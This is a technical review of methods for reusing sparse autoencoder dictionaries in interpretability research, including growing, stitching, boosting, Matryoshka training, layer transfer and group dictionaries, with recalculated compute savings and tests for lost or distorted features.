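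If these combinations are undesirable, keeping the narrow latents could be a benefit of growth besides saving compute. A dictionary with frozen latents for "blue" and "square" already reconstructs blue squares well, so it is less likely to learn a "blue square" latent. This would suit someone who wants general latents and can accept a higher L0.

### Moving latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one

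In an Alignment Forum post that preceded the paper, Bussmann and Leask tested which latents in a wide dictionary carry new information. Their method, SAE stitching, adds the contribution of a latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow dictionary's reconstruction and measures the change in squared error, without any retraining. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, each trained on 300 million tokens.

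Each latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary was scored by the highest cosine between its decoder column and any column in the 768-latent dictionary. Of the 657 latents with a cosine of at most 0.7, called novel latents, 628 lowered the error when inserted alone and 29 raised it. Of the other 879, called reconstruction latents, 281 lowered the error and 598 raised it. The 0.7 threshold correctly predicts whether a latent lowers or raises the error for 80% of all latents, with 96% accuracy for novel latents and 68% for reconstruction latents.

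A reconstruction latent usually raises the error because the narrow dictionary already represents its feature. If the old latent reconstructs the feature at full strength, the inserted one adds it again, and the output overshoots. Novel latents represent features that the narrow dictionary lacks. For example, the wide dictionary has a latent for "make sure", but its closest match in the narrow dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 and responds to words such as "suggest" and "report". Inserting all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%. The wide dictionary's own error is 18% lower than the narrow one's, so these latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

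The remaining wide latents have to replace narrow ones. Leask and colleagues link each wide latent to every narrow latent whose cosine with it is above the threshold, and swap each connected group as a whole. Some groups are one-to-one, such as a pair of latents for the word "with" whose cosine is 0.99. In others, one latent splits into several, or several merge. Swapping nearly always lowers L0, but its effect on error is less clear. In the post, most swaps raised the error when done alone, while in the paper, swapping lowered it on average once the novel latents were in place.

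For growing a dictionary, the counts matter more than the swaps. The wide dictionary has 1,536 latents, 768 more than the narrow one. If every narrow latent has at least one counterpart, the 768 narrow latents correspond to 879 wide ones, so only 111 of the extra latents match old ones and the other 657 are new. Copying the narrow latents would then give about half of the wide dictionary a good start, but duplicating them to fill the rest would start most of the extra latents in the wrong place. Random latents, or latents trained on the reconstruction error, would be better starting points for the new ones.

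That conclusion comes from dictionaries with an expansion factor of 1 or 2, far below the usual 16 or 32. Splitting may account for more of the growth at larger widths. How many latents fall into each group also depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two *Gemma Scope* dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Both works start from the wide dictionary and look for matches in the narrow one, but growth also depends on how many narrow latents have a close match in the wide dictionary.

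Bussmann and Leask also used stitching to grow a small dictionary into a larger one. They began with the 768-latent dictionary, went through the larger ones in order of size, and added every latent whose cosine similarity with each latent already collected was below 0.7. Then they retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens. A combined dictionary of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the original with 98,304, but it benefited from having many more active latents. At 10,485 latents, the combined dictionary's L0 was 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary 12,288-latent dictionary. The method also requires the larger dictionaries to be trained first, so it can't replace training them.

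### A test of growing from 512 to 4,096 latents

The most direct test of growth is a small, undated blog study, *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*. It uses dictionaries trained on the output of the feedforward block in GELU-1L, a single-layer language model. Latent 240 in a 512-latent dictionary fires on hyphens in many contexts. An earlier 4,096-latent dictionary had a more specific latent for hyphens after a counting word, as in "multi-millionaire". The aim was to split latent 240 in this way reliably, without training an ordinary wide dictionary.

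The training runs differed in three ways besides the random seed. The wide dictionary started from random weights or from the 512-latent dictionary's weights, with or without normalizing them. The training text was either the full dataset or the subset on which latent 240 had a value above 2. The loss was either the usual one or one computed with latent 240 set to zero, so that other latents had to replace its contribution.

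| Run | Starting weights | Text | Latent 240 in the loss | Did it split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow dictionary, normalized | Full | Set to zero | Yes, but not robustly |
| 2 | Narrow dictionary, normalized | Full | Set to zero | No |
| 3 | Narrow dictionary | Full | Set to zero | No |
| 4, 5, 6 | Random | Filtered | Normal | Yes, all three |
| 7, 8, 9 | Narrow dictionary | Filtered | Normal | Yes, all three |
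| 10 | Narrow dictionary, normalized | Filtered | Normal | No |
| 11 | Narrow dictionary, normalization unclear | Filtered | Set to zero | Partly |
| 12 | Random, only 512 latents | Filtered | Normal | No |

Run 2 repeated run 1 with another seed and failed, so run 1's success may have been luck. Run 11 produced two of the three expected specific latents but not the one for hyphens after a number. Its weights were normalized according to its description, but not according to the table of settings.

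Every run in which the latent reliably split used filtered text. The warm start didn't cause the split, since runs 4 to 6 succeeded from random weights and all three warm-started runs on the full text failed or proved unrepeatable. Run 12 failed with only 512 latents and run 10 failed with normalized copied weights, so filtered text alone wasn't enough. Run 10 used the same seed as runs 6 and 7, which both succeeded, so normalizing the copied weights may have done some damage, although one run isn't enough to establish that.

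The table lacks two comparisons. The first is the warm start with full text and the normal loss, which is the ordinary way to grow a dictionary. The post says the warm start was ineffective by itself but lists no run for it. The second is random weights on full text. The post says only that several such dictionaries didn't split latent 240 consistently.

The filter is also odd because it kept about 72% of the dataset, a lot for text chosen by a single hyphen latent. Of the nine runs on the filtered text, six split the latent fully, one split it partly and two failed, whereas splitting on the full text was unreliable. The post doesn't explain why removing only 28% of the text would help.

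The warm start did speed up training. A plot shows the loss falling much faster than from random weights, and run 9 split the latent after 26.2 million tokens. Other runs trained for 2 billion tokens but may have needed fewer. The post leaves measuring how much data the standard start requires to future work. It also doesn't explain how the weights of 512 latents filled 4,096 places, so its result can't be attributed to either random additions or duplication.

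This result proves very little because it covers only 1 of 512 latents in a one-layer model, and the author chose that latent because a wider dictionary had already split it. Hyphens are also common and easy to recognize. A rare or abstract feature might behave quite differently, and the study gives no figures for the other 511 latents.

The GPT-2 dictionaries that Bussmann and Leask trained would allow a better test. A researcher could grow the 12,288-latent dictionary to 24,576 latents in each of the three ways and train another 24,576-latent dictionary from scratch, keeping L0 equal and recording the error throughout. The existing 24,576-latent dictionary provides a reference, with a squared error of 1.33 and an L0 of 43 after 300 million tokens. To measure how much growing a dictionary reduces training, the token count for each grown dictionary should include the tokens used to train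 the narrow one.

### Adding latents to a frozen dictionary

The third method has better evidence, though mainly for adding a few latents for a particular kind of text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) introduced SAE Boost, which freezes a general dictionary and trains new latents to predict its reconstruction error. They trained 1,024 new latents with a separate sparsity budget, averaging 5 active per token beside the old dictionary's 50. The new latents take the original activation as input rather than the error, so the two sets can run in parallel as a single dictionary.

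They tested it on activations from layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, with 1 billion tokens each of chemistry text, Russian text and United Nations debates. They compared it with adding 1,024 trainable latents directly to the frozen dictionary, fine-tuning all the old weights, and a version of stitching that fine-tunes a copy of the dictionary and transfers the 1,024 latents that changed most. The table gives explained variance, with L0 in brackets. The last column gives the range on general text after adapting to each of the three domains.

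| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.693 (56) | 0.571 (47) | 0.455 (57) | 0.719 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 (61) | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.717–0.719 |
| Latents added directly | 0.774 (64) | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.708–0.716 |
| Stitching | 0.703 (57) | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) | 0.702–0.719 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.850 (50) | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) | 0.448–0.517 |

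Fine-tuning everything gave by far the best reconstruction of the new text but ruined the dictionary for general text. Freezing the old weights avoided this with little downside, and a few extra active latents per token removed between a quarter and a half of the unexplained variance. SAE Boost also worked on a public Llama-3.1-8B dictionary, though the gain on Russian was much smaller there (from 0.657 to 0.713).

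The choice between SAE Boost and adding latents directly is less clear than Koriagin and colleagues suggest. Direct addition reconstructed chemistry and Russian text better, but used more active latents. Both methods solve the same reconstruction problem, by the identity at the start of this section, so the separate sparsity budget probably explains most of the difference. Koriagin and colleagues also varied this budget on UN debates. There, SAE Boost with 10 extra latents per token reached 0.781 at an L0 of 66, slightly better than direct addition's 0.774 at an L0 of 64. There are no such figures for chemistry or Russian text.

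One version of direct addition also tested duplication by starting the new latents as copies of the old latents most active on UN debates. Only the copies were trained, so they could move away from the originals and the symmetry problem didn't arise. The result was 0.770, compared with 0.774 for random starting values at the same L0. Copying active latents gave no advantage after 1 billion tokens, although it might have helped earlier in training. This fits the stitching result, in which most of the added latents had no close match in the narrow dictionary.

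New latents need a fair amount of training before they are safe to add. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, they could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%, because they fired where they weren't useful. Beyond about 200 million tokens, the change was under 1%.

SAE Boost enlarges a dictionary only slightly: adding 1,024 latents to the Llama dictionary's 32,768 is an increase of about 3%. The closest evidence on doubling a dictionary or more is in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Gadgil, Lin and Lee used boosting, training eight narrow dictionaries in turn, each on the error left by the ones before it. They compared the set with a single dictionary of the same total width, trained to have a similar L0. Stability is the MMCS between the latents of one training run and those of the other runs.

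| Model | Explained variance, one narrow | One wide | Eight in turn | Stability, one wide | Eight in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 0.372 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.204 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.268 | 0.583 |

On all three models, adding latents in stages reconstructed activations better than training them all at once. If the wide dictionary was trained on the same 800 million tokens as each narrow one, the two approaches used about the same compute on dictionary weights.

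The wide dictionaries may have been a weak baseline, however. Their stability of 0.204 on Pythia-160M is not far above what random directions would give in a space of that size, which suggests that many of their latents never converged. The eight-part set's advantage was also smaller on practical tasks. When a classifier had to recognize a concept from one latent in a Pythia-70M dictionary, the eight-part set did better on two of four datasets, tied on one and did worse on the fourth.

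The eight dictionaries also don't merge into one. Each later dictionary takes the remaining error as its input, so computing its latents requires running all the earlier ones first. Whether a latent in the eighth fires depends on how well the first seven reconstructed that token. In SAE Boost, the new latents don't depend on the old ones this way. Someone who wants one wide dictionary would therefore do better to train the new latents to predict the error from the original activation, but Gadgil and colleagues didn't test that version.

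### Starting with the wide dictionary

The opposite approach is to train the wide dictionary first and take the narrow ones from it. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared two ways to do this on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536.

The first is pruning. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so a researcher can sort them by average squared value and keep only the top ones. This works because a few latents account for much of the total squared value. Average squared values fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27, and even faster among the least active latents.

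The second is a Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, which Bussmann and colleagues and Nabeshima also proposed independently in 2024. Its training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{m} c_m \,\|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ uses only the first $m$ latents, and $c_m$ is the weight given to that width. The first 16,384 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 32,768, and so on. This should discourage absorption in the inner latents. If a general latent failed to fire on "short", the narrow dictionary's error would rise, because it may have no specific latent to cover that word.

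Both methods gave narrow dictionaries about as good as ones trained separately at the same width. Matryoshka training reconstructed activations better than pruning at every width tested, but its latents were harder to interpret. When Peter and Søgaard had Llama 3.1 70B predict each latent's values from a written description, the predictions were less accurate than for ordinary TopK dictionaries. Within the Matryoshka dictionary, the average correlation was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost.

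Heavy pruning loses more. When pruned to 16,384 latents, the 65,536-latent dictionary still beat one trained at that width, but the 32,768-latent dictionary pruned to the same size beat both. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting. If a wide dictionary has three base64 latents, pruning might keep the one for letters and drop the other two, leaving some base64 text without a latent, whereas a dictionary trained at the narrow width would have one latent for all base64 text.

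All of these dictionaries were trained on 50 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for those in *Gemma Scope*. The widest may have been far from converged, and longer training could change how well its top latents compare with a separately trained narrow dictionary.

Pruning and Matryoshka training save a limited amount of compute, because the widest dictionary takes most of it. Training all three widths separately takes 1.75 times the compute of training the widest alone if each uses the same number of tokens, or about 1.44 times if narrower dictionaries need fewer tokens, as Gao and colleagues found. In the second case, pruning would save about 30% of the total, while Matryoshka training would save only about 13% because it makes each step about 1.25 times as long. Growing could in principle save more, because it aims to shorten the training of the widest dictionary.

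## How much compute the shortcuts save

The published compute savings are 25 to 46% for copying dictionaries between layers and 42 to 54% for group dictionaries. The first version of the group paper also claimed a speedup of "up to 6x". These figures are hard to compare because some are based on training tokens, some on arithmetic operations, and the 6x figure seems to be based on the number of dictionaries. Measured the same way, both methods save between 20 and 40% of the compute on Pythia-160M.

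### Copying between layers

Suppose a share $s$ of a model's layers start from a copied dictionary, and each copy trains on a fraction $r$ of the tokens that a from-scratch run uses. The remaining layers need full runs, so relative to training every layer from scratch,

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \big[(1-s) + s\,r\big] = s\,(1-r)$$

The saving is the share of layers not trained from scratch, multiplied by the share of tokens that fine-tuning avoids. On the alternate-layer schedule $s$ is one half, so the saving can't exceed 50% however short the fine-tuning is. For Pythia-160M, Ghilardi and colleagues count 12 billion tokens for 12 from-scratch runs. Six full runs plus six copies at 100 million tokens each come to 6.6 billion, a saving of 45%. With 500 million tokens per copy the total is 9 billion and the saving is 25%. (Their appendix prints the 25% as 9B/12B, which is 75%. The numerator should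 be the 3 billion tokens saved.)

The paper's main text gives different figures, a 42% reduction in training steps for forward transfer and 46% for backward. It refers to the appendix for details, but the appendix doesn't show how either figure was calculated. For the formula to give these figures, the copies would have to be trained on about 160 million and 80 million tokens, but the experiment saved checkpoints only at multiples of 100 million. The derived range of 25 to 45% is safer to quote.

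A different schedule could pass the 50% limit without copying from a copy. It would train layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 from scratch and copy each dictionary both backward and forward, which covers all 12 layers. With 100 million tokens per copy, this takes 4.8 billion tokens and saves 60%. Ghilardi and colleagues don't propose this schedule, but they trained all eight of the copies it needs. Those copies have an average normalized CE-loss score of 0.953 after 100 million tokens, compared with 0.938 for the six copies in the forward schedule. The normalized score is an imperfect guide, as explained earlier, but it gives no reason to think this schedule is worse.

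### A chain through the whole model

The extreme case is to train one dictionary from scratch and pass it from layer to layer. Nobody has tested this. If each of the 11 links in a 12-layer model took 100 million tokens, the total would be

$$1 + 11 \times 0.1 = 2.1 \text{ billion tokens}$$

instead of 12 billion, a saving of 82.5%.

Each copy in a chain may inherit the flaws of the one before it. If each link lowered the CE-loss score by 0.005 and later training never recovered the loss, the last dictionary would be 0.055 short after 11 links, which is a lot on a measure where most dictionaries score close to 1. The shortfalls need not add up this way, because fine-tuning may correct some of the inherited error at each step. Dead latents are a more likely problem, because Chen and colleagues found that they tend to stay dead when a dictionary moves to a new activation space. A chain would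 pass them along and could add more at every link.

Starting in the middle would help without increasing the token count. If one branch runs forward from layer 5 to layer 11 and another runs backward from layer 5 to layer 0, no dictionary is more than six copies away from the original.

### Group dictionaries

For group dictionaries, Ghilardi and colleagues count arithmetic operations (FLOPs) and include the language model's own. In the notation used earlier, with $A$ for generating activations, $T$ for training one dictionary, $L$ layers and $G$ groups, the saving is

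$$\Delta(G) = 1 - \frac{A + G\,T}{A + L\,T}$$

$A$ is the same with or without grouping, so the saving is less than $1 - G/L$. The published totals are for dictionaries with an expansion factor of 16, each trained on 1 billion vectors. These totals are meant to cover all layers but appear to omit the separate dictionary that the last layer needs.

The evidence is the difference between the two totals, which should equal $T$ times the number of dictionaries avoided. $T$ can be estimated independently. Multiplying an activation vector by one of the dictionary's two matrices takes about $2nm$ operations, where $n$ is the activation dimension and $m$ the width. Training needs five such multiplications per vector: one forward pass through each matrix, one gradient calculation for each, and one backward pass through the decoder. $T$ is therefore about $10nm$ operations times the number of training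 vectors. Dividing the published differences by this estimate gives 6.0, 15.0 and 10.0 dictionaries avoided for the three models. These match the number of layers minus the number of groups, which is 12 − 6, 24 − 9 and 16 − 6. If the grouped totals had included a last-layer dictionary, the results would have been 5, 14 and 9.

The corrected figures below include the missing dictionary. They are recalculated from the published totals, and Ghilardi and colleagues don't report them. Operations are in units of $10^{18}$.

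| Model | One dictionary per layer | Groups, as published | Published saving | Groups plus last layer | Corrected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% | 0.86 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% | 2.38 | 50% |
| Pythia-1B | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% | 6.44 | 48% |

The correction matters most for the smallest model, because it adds one dictionary to only six. If a researcher doesn't need the last layer, leaving it out of both totals gives savings of 38%, 52% and 51%.

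### The claim of a sixfold speedup

In the first version of the group paper, Ghilardi and colleagues gave the speedup as "at least" $(L-1)/k$ for a model with $L$ layers split into $k$ groups. They tested one to five groups on Pythia-160M, for which this formula gives speedups between 11 and 2.2. They don't say how many groups the "up to 6x" refers to, but two groups fit best, at 11/2 = 5.5.

The ratio $(L-1)/k$ is an upper bound on the speedup because it leaves out the last layer and the activations, which take the same compute either way. Two groups plus a last-layer dictionary make three dictionaries instead of 12. At the expansion factor of 8 used in that version, and with the value of $A$ implied by the later totals, the speedup is about 2.2.

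The later version also uses more groups, six for Pythia-160M. The two claims differ more than they appear to, because they use different units. A sixfold speedup saves 83% of the compute, whereas the published saving of 42.5% is a 1.7-fold speedup. With the last layer included, the speedups for the three models are between 1.5-fold and 2-fold.

### Both methods on one scale

The figures for layer transfer leave out $A$, so they look better than the figures for groups when the two are compared directly. In the totals above, generating activations takes about 15% of the compute when every layer has its own dictionary, so the saving in total compute is the saving in dictionary training multiplied by the remaining 85%. The table shows the total savings for Pythia-160M with an expansion factor of 16, assuming that one pass of the language model supplies all the activations. The layer-transfer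 experiment used a factor of 8, so these rows compare compute and not quality.

| Method | Full-length runs | Training vectors (billions) | Dictionary training saved | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer from scratch | 12 | 12.0 | – | – |
| Alternate layers copied, 500M tokens each | 6 | 9.0 | 25% | 21% |
| Alternate layers copied, 100M tokens each | 6 | 6.6 | 45% | 38% |
| Six groups and the last layer | 7 | 7.0 | 42% | 35% |
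| Two copies from each of four layers, 100M tokens each | 4 | 4.8 | 60% | 51% |
| One chain, 100M tokens per link (untested) | 1 | 2.1 | 82.5% | 70% |

Unlike grouping, copying requires the researcher to either store the activations for the copied layers or run the language model again, because a copy can't start training until its source is finished. Storing 100 million vectors of 768 numbers at 32-bit precision takes about 307 gigabytes per layer, or 1.8 terabytes for six layers. Storing 500 million vectors for each of the six layers takes 9.2 terabytes. Running the model again avoids the storage but lowers the total saving by about 1.5 percentage points in the 100-million-token case and 8 points in the 500-million-token case, where the remaining saving is 13%.

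Ghilardi and colleagues used an expansion factor of 8 for layer transfer, which halves the compute for each dictionary but not for the activations. Their savings of 45% and 25% then become about 33% and 18% of total compute if the activations are stored, or about 30% and 5% if the model runs again.

Ghilardi and colleagues expect the benefits to be greater for larger models. The absolute saving will certainly be larger, but the percentage need not be. In a standard transformer, one layer has about $12n^2$ weights and takes about $24n^2$ operations per token, while a dictionary with expansion factor $c$ takes $10cn^2$. Both grow with the square of $n$, so the share of compute spent on activations is roughly

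$$\frac{24}{24 + 10c}$$

whatever the size of the model. That is 23% at an expansion factor of 8, 13% at 16 and 7% at 32. (The published totals imply slightly more than 13%, probably because this estimate ignores the model's output layer.) If researchers keep the width fixed as models get larger, the percentage saving actually falls. A dictionary of 16,384 latents on activations of 4,096 numbers has an expansion factor of only 4, and activations then take about 38% of the compute. Halving the dictionary training would save 31% of the total. Larger models could still do better if their layers are similar enough to form larger groups.

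Some comparisons of dictionary methods exclude the language model's forward pass. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does so when it measures the compute per token of a new training method, because the forward pass is identical for every method it compares. This is reasonable for ranking methods, but it overstates the percentage of total compute saved, by 7 percentage points for group dictionaries on Pythia-160M.

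### Operations, hours and hardware

Saving operations doesn't always save time. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) trains a dictionary to reconstruct well with many different numbers of active latents, which adds terms to the loss. Computing only every eighth term cuts the operations for this loss eightfold in theory, without hurting performance. But this saves hardly any time, because even the full version takes almost the same time per step as an ordinary TopK dictionary. Reuse should save time more directly because it removes whole training runs or parts of them, but neither the layer-transfer paper nor the group paper reports training hours.

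*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* lists 4.8 hours on one A100 graphics card for standard SAE training on Pythia-1B, and 8.2 hours on Gemma 2 2B. If each dictionary took 4.8 hours, training one for every layer of Pythia-1B would take 77 hours, and training the seven that grouping requires would take 34. The paper also lists 24.8 hours on Pythia-1B for end-to-end training, which sends gradients back through the language model. Each end-to-end dictionary needs its own passes through the model, so $A$ is no longer shared. Training fewer of them should therefore save a larger fraction of the total compute, though nobody has tested reuse with end-to-end dictionaries.

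With enough hardware to train every layer at once, copying delays the full set. Twelve graphics cards can train 12 dictionaries in the time one card takes to process 1 billion tokens. On the alternate-layer schedule, half the cards must then process another 100 to 500 million tokens, so the set takes 10 to 50% longer if speeds are equal. A chain of copies starting at layer 0 would take 2.1 times as long, and a chain starting in the middle would take 1.6 times as long. Group dictionaries don't depend on each other, so they finish when the separate ones would have and use seven cards instead of 12.

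### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas leave out the runs needed to find the right settings, and reuse doesn't necessarily shorten those runs. If choosing the learning rate and sparsity penalty takes the equivalent of six full runs under either approach, the totals rise to 18 billion tokens from scratch and 12.6 billion with copies at 10%. The saving then falls from 45% to 30%. Copying may also need its own search, because the fine-tuning runs have a separate learning rate.

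Choosing the groups takes little compute if the published threshold holds for the model in question, because measuring angular distances takes 10 million tokens, 1% of the text used for training. Finding a new threshold takes much more. Trying every stage of the merging on a 12-layer model requires 22 dictionaries, nearly twice the 12 needed to train each layer separately: 11 for the single layers, 10 for the merged groups and one for the last layer.

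Checking the result also takes compute, since the obvious way to test a copied dictionary is to train one from scratch for the same layer. Doing this for two of the six copied layers raises the total from 6.6 to 8.6 billion tokens and cuts the saving to 28%. Ghilardi and colleagues checked every copy in their own transfer experiment, which used 23 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as training every layer's dictionary from scratch. Later users can skip these checks only to the extent that they trust the results to hold for their own models.

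Estimates that omit labelling understate the saving from group dictionaries, because fewer dictionaries have fewer latents to label. The language model's forward pass doesn't reduce this labelling saving. Including the last layer, grouping cuts the number of latents by 42% in Pythia-160M, 58% in Pythia-410M and 56% in Pythia-1B. Copying leaves the number of latents unchanged, so it saves labelling only if the old labels still apply.

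### What a fair comparison requires

All these savings are relative to training every dictionary on the full billion tokens, but shorter training runs might do nearly as well.

- **Equal total compute.** The 6.6 billion tokens of the alternate-layer schedule would also pay for 12 from-scratch runs of 550 million tokens each. Reuse is worthwhile if its 12 dictionaries are better on average than those. The total should include the source dictionary, unless the researcher needs it anyway or someone else has published it.
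- **A from-scratch run stopped at the same token count.** Comparing a copy after 100 million tokens with a random start after 100 million isolates the benefit of the copied weights.
- **Equal L0.** Otherwise a difference in sparsity could pass for a benefit of reuse.

The layer-transfer experiment meets none of them. But Ghilardi and colleagues may already have the checkpoints needed to fill in the missing learning curves, because their settings list one every 100 million tokens. If they saved the from-scratch runs at that interval, scoring those checkpoints would show how much of a head start the copies had, with no new training.

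The group experiments meet two of the conditions, equal L0 and equal training compute. Ghilardi and colleagues did not include shorter full-width runs, so their results are evidence that grouping works better than narrowing, but not that it works better than stopping early.

Among the tests on language models, Chen and colleagues' transfer between models comes closest to meeting all three conditions, which makes its 30 to 50% saving more credible. However, that figure leaves out the compute for the source dictionary and the activations. Yu and colleagues' savings of 20 to 35% came from growing language models, not dictionaries. No study of copying dictionaries between layers, sharing them among layers or widening them meets all three conditions.

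For layer transfer on Pythia-160M, the missing equal-compute test would take another 6.6 billion training tokens, about half as many as the 12 original dictionaries took. It would need either TopK dictionaries or sparsity penalties tuned to keep L0 equal, and each 550-million-token run should have its own learning-rate decay.

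## Whether reused dictionaries lose or distort features

Reusing a dictionary to save compute is of little use if the dictionary has no latent for the feature a researcher is studying, or if its latents no longer match their labels. Reconstruction scores can't rule out either problem, so researchers have to test the latents directly.

### Lost, copied and distorted

A feature is lost when the layer represents it but no latent in the dictionary captures it. Testing for this requires a list of features that doesn't come from the dictionary under test. The list can include labelled concepts that a simple classifier can detect in the layer's activations, or latents that recur across several dictionaries newly trained on that layer. A listed feature counts as lost if no latent responds to it and no decoder column points in a similar direction, usually defined as a cosine similarity of at least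 0.7.

A latent is copied when it keeps the meaning it had in the source dictionary. Researchers can test this by running the same text through both dictionaries, each on its own layer, and comparing the tokens on which the latent fires. Copying is desirable if the new layer still represents the feature.

A latent is distorted when its direction or its firing pattern no longer fits the layer. The test for direction compares the decoder column with the average activation on tokens with the feature minus the average on tokens without it. The test for firing pattern counts how often the latent fires when the feature is present and when it is absent. A latent that has switched cleanly to a new feature passes both tests for that feature, although it is no longer a copy of the original latent.

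Any of these outcomes can occur even when reconstruction is good. Suppose a feature appears once in 100,000 tokens and its contribution has a squared length of 25, on a layer where the variance is 50. Losing it would raise the average squared error by 0.00025 and the FVU by 0.000005. Losing 3,000 such features would raise the FVU by 0.015, the average increase from using group dictionaries.

Distortion need not affect the reconstruction at all. Let $u$ be the true direction of a feature and $w$ a perpendicular direction that means nothing, and suppose the dictionary has these two columns:

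$$d_1 = 0.8u + 0.6w, \qquad d_2 = 0.8u - 0.6w$$

Each column is 37 degrees away from $u$, but $d_1 + d_2 = 1.6u$. When both latents fire with a value of 1, they therefore reconstruct the feature perfectly at a strength of 1.6, and the misalignment shows up only as one extra active latent.

Copying a dictionary to the next layer usually helps reconstruction, because the residual stream carries forward directions from earlier layers. For example, a copied latent for the word "not" still lowers the error at the next layer, even if that layer has added a direction for claims that the sentence denies and the dictionary has no latent for that direction.

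### What happened to latents copied between layers

In the layer-transfer experiment on Pythia-160M, Ghilardi and colleagues used MMCS to compare each fine-tuned copy with the from-scratch dictionary for the same layer. Similarity falls with depth, which they describe as a slight divergence. It drops sharply for the copy that was initialized from the last layer's dictionary and fine-tuned on the second-to-last layer, and they advise caution there. That copy still had a normalized CE-loss score of 0.976. It preserved next-token performance almost as well as the from-scratch dictionary while using noticeably different directions.

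They also found that many latents kept the meaning they had in the source dictionary, especially the easily interpretable ones. To measure this, they made three lists of tokens for each latent: the output tokens its decoder column promotes most, those it promotes least, and the tokens on which it fires most strongly. The copying score is the percentage of tokens shared by the source latent and the copied latent with the same number. Backward transfer scored lower than forward transfer for every source layer except layer 1.

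The structure of the residual stream may explain this difference. A layer 8 dictionary has latents for features that layer 8 writes, which don't yet exist at layer 7. In a backward copy, training must therefore repurpose those latents or they die. In a forward copy, most of the old features are still in the stream, so most latents can stay unchanged. On this account, the lower backward score reflects adaptation rather than damage, but the score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

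The score also counts dead latents as mostly copied. A latent that never fires on the new layer gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its decoder column doesn't change. Two of the latent's three lists depend only on that column, so they stay identical. If the lists are equally long, a dead latent scores about 67%.

The published example is latent 949 in the dictionary for layer 8. Its strongest activations show a recognisably similar pattern in that dictionary, in the backward copy for layer 7 and in the forward copy for layer 9. This shows that a latent can keep its meaning in both directions, but it's one latent out of 6,144.

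### Logit attribution and human ratings

Ghilardi and colleagues also measured how much latents contribute directly to the model's answer, using 64 handwritten prompts that each had a correct and a wrong answer. A latent's attribution is its value $f_i$ times the effect of its decoder column $v_i$ on the difference between the two answers' logits. On average, attribution was higher for forward copies than for dictionaries trained from scratch and lower for backward copies, although backward copies had better average reconstruction than forward copies.

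This looks like a conflict between two measures of quality, but the attribution average may say little about individual latents. Write $g$ for the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the activation. Averaging over all $m$ latents, with signs kept, gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,(v_i \cdot g) = \frac{1}{m}\,(\hat{x} - b_d)\cdot g$$

because the latents' contributions add up to the reconstruction minus the decoder bias. Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction and bias therefore get the same average, however different their latents are. A higher value isn't necessarily better either, since even a perfect reconstruction only reaches $(x - b_d)\cdot g / m$.

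As with the reconstruction scores, the forward average leaves out layer 0 and the backward average leaves out layer 11. If attribution is larger near the output, these omissions alone would put the forward average above the from-scratch average and the backward average below it.

Human annotators judged 32 randomly chosen latents from each dictionary, based on the tokens that activated them and the output tokens they promoted or suppressed. The share of interpretable latents did not differ significantly between forward copies, backward copies and dictionaries trained from scratch.

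A sample of 32 latents can detect only large differences. If 70% of a dictionary's latents are interpretable, the sampling error is about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Pooling all the layers gives roughly 350 latents per method, which still leaves an uncertainty of about 7 points in the difference between two methods. The annotators also judged only whether a latent had a clear meaning, so an exact copy of a latent would pass even if its meaning were irrelevant to the new layer.

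Ghilardi and colleagues raise the main concern, that copying "may prevent the fine-tuned SAEs from discovering new, layer-specific features". They leave the question to future work, and none of the measures above resolves it. MMCS comes closest, but interpreting it requires knowing how similar two ordinary dictionaries for the same layer would be.

### Latents in group dictionaries

A group dictionary has no source latents to copy, so the main risks are loss and distortion. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi and colleagues computed the MMCS from each single-layer dictionary to every group dictionary, the right order for detecting loss. For each layer, the MMCS was highest for the group dictionary whose training included that layer.

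This result shows that a group dictionary learns directions particular to its own layers, but it doesn't show how many single-layer latents the dictionary misses. For example, an average cosine of 0.82 could come from every latent having a match at 0.82, in which case all of them are present but slightly rotated. The average would be the same if 80% of the latents had a match at 0.95 and the other 20%, with a closest match at 0.3, were missing. The share of latents above a cutoff would distinguish the two cases.

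Ghilardi and colleagues also recorded how often each latent fired at each layer of its group, over 1 million tokens. Latents typically fired most at one layer and less often at neighbouring ones. Those that peaked at the first or last layer of a group were more specific to that layer. Firing was spread more widely across layers in the early part of a model and in the larger models. Group dictionaries thus contain both shared latents and latents that fire mainly at one layer. This fits the earlier finding that group dictionaries can reconstruct layers 45 degrees apart.

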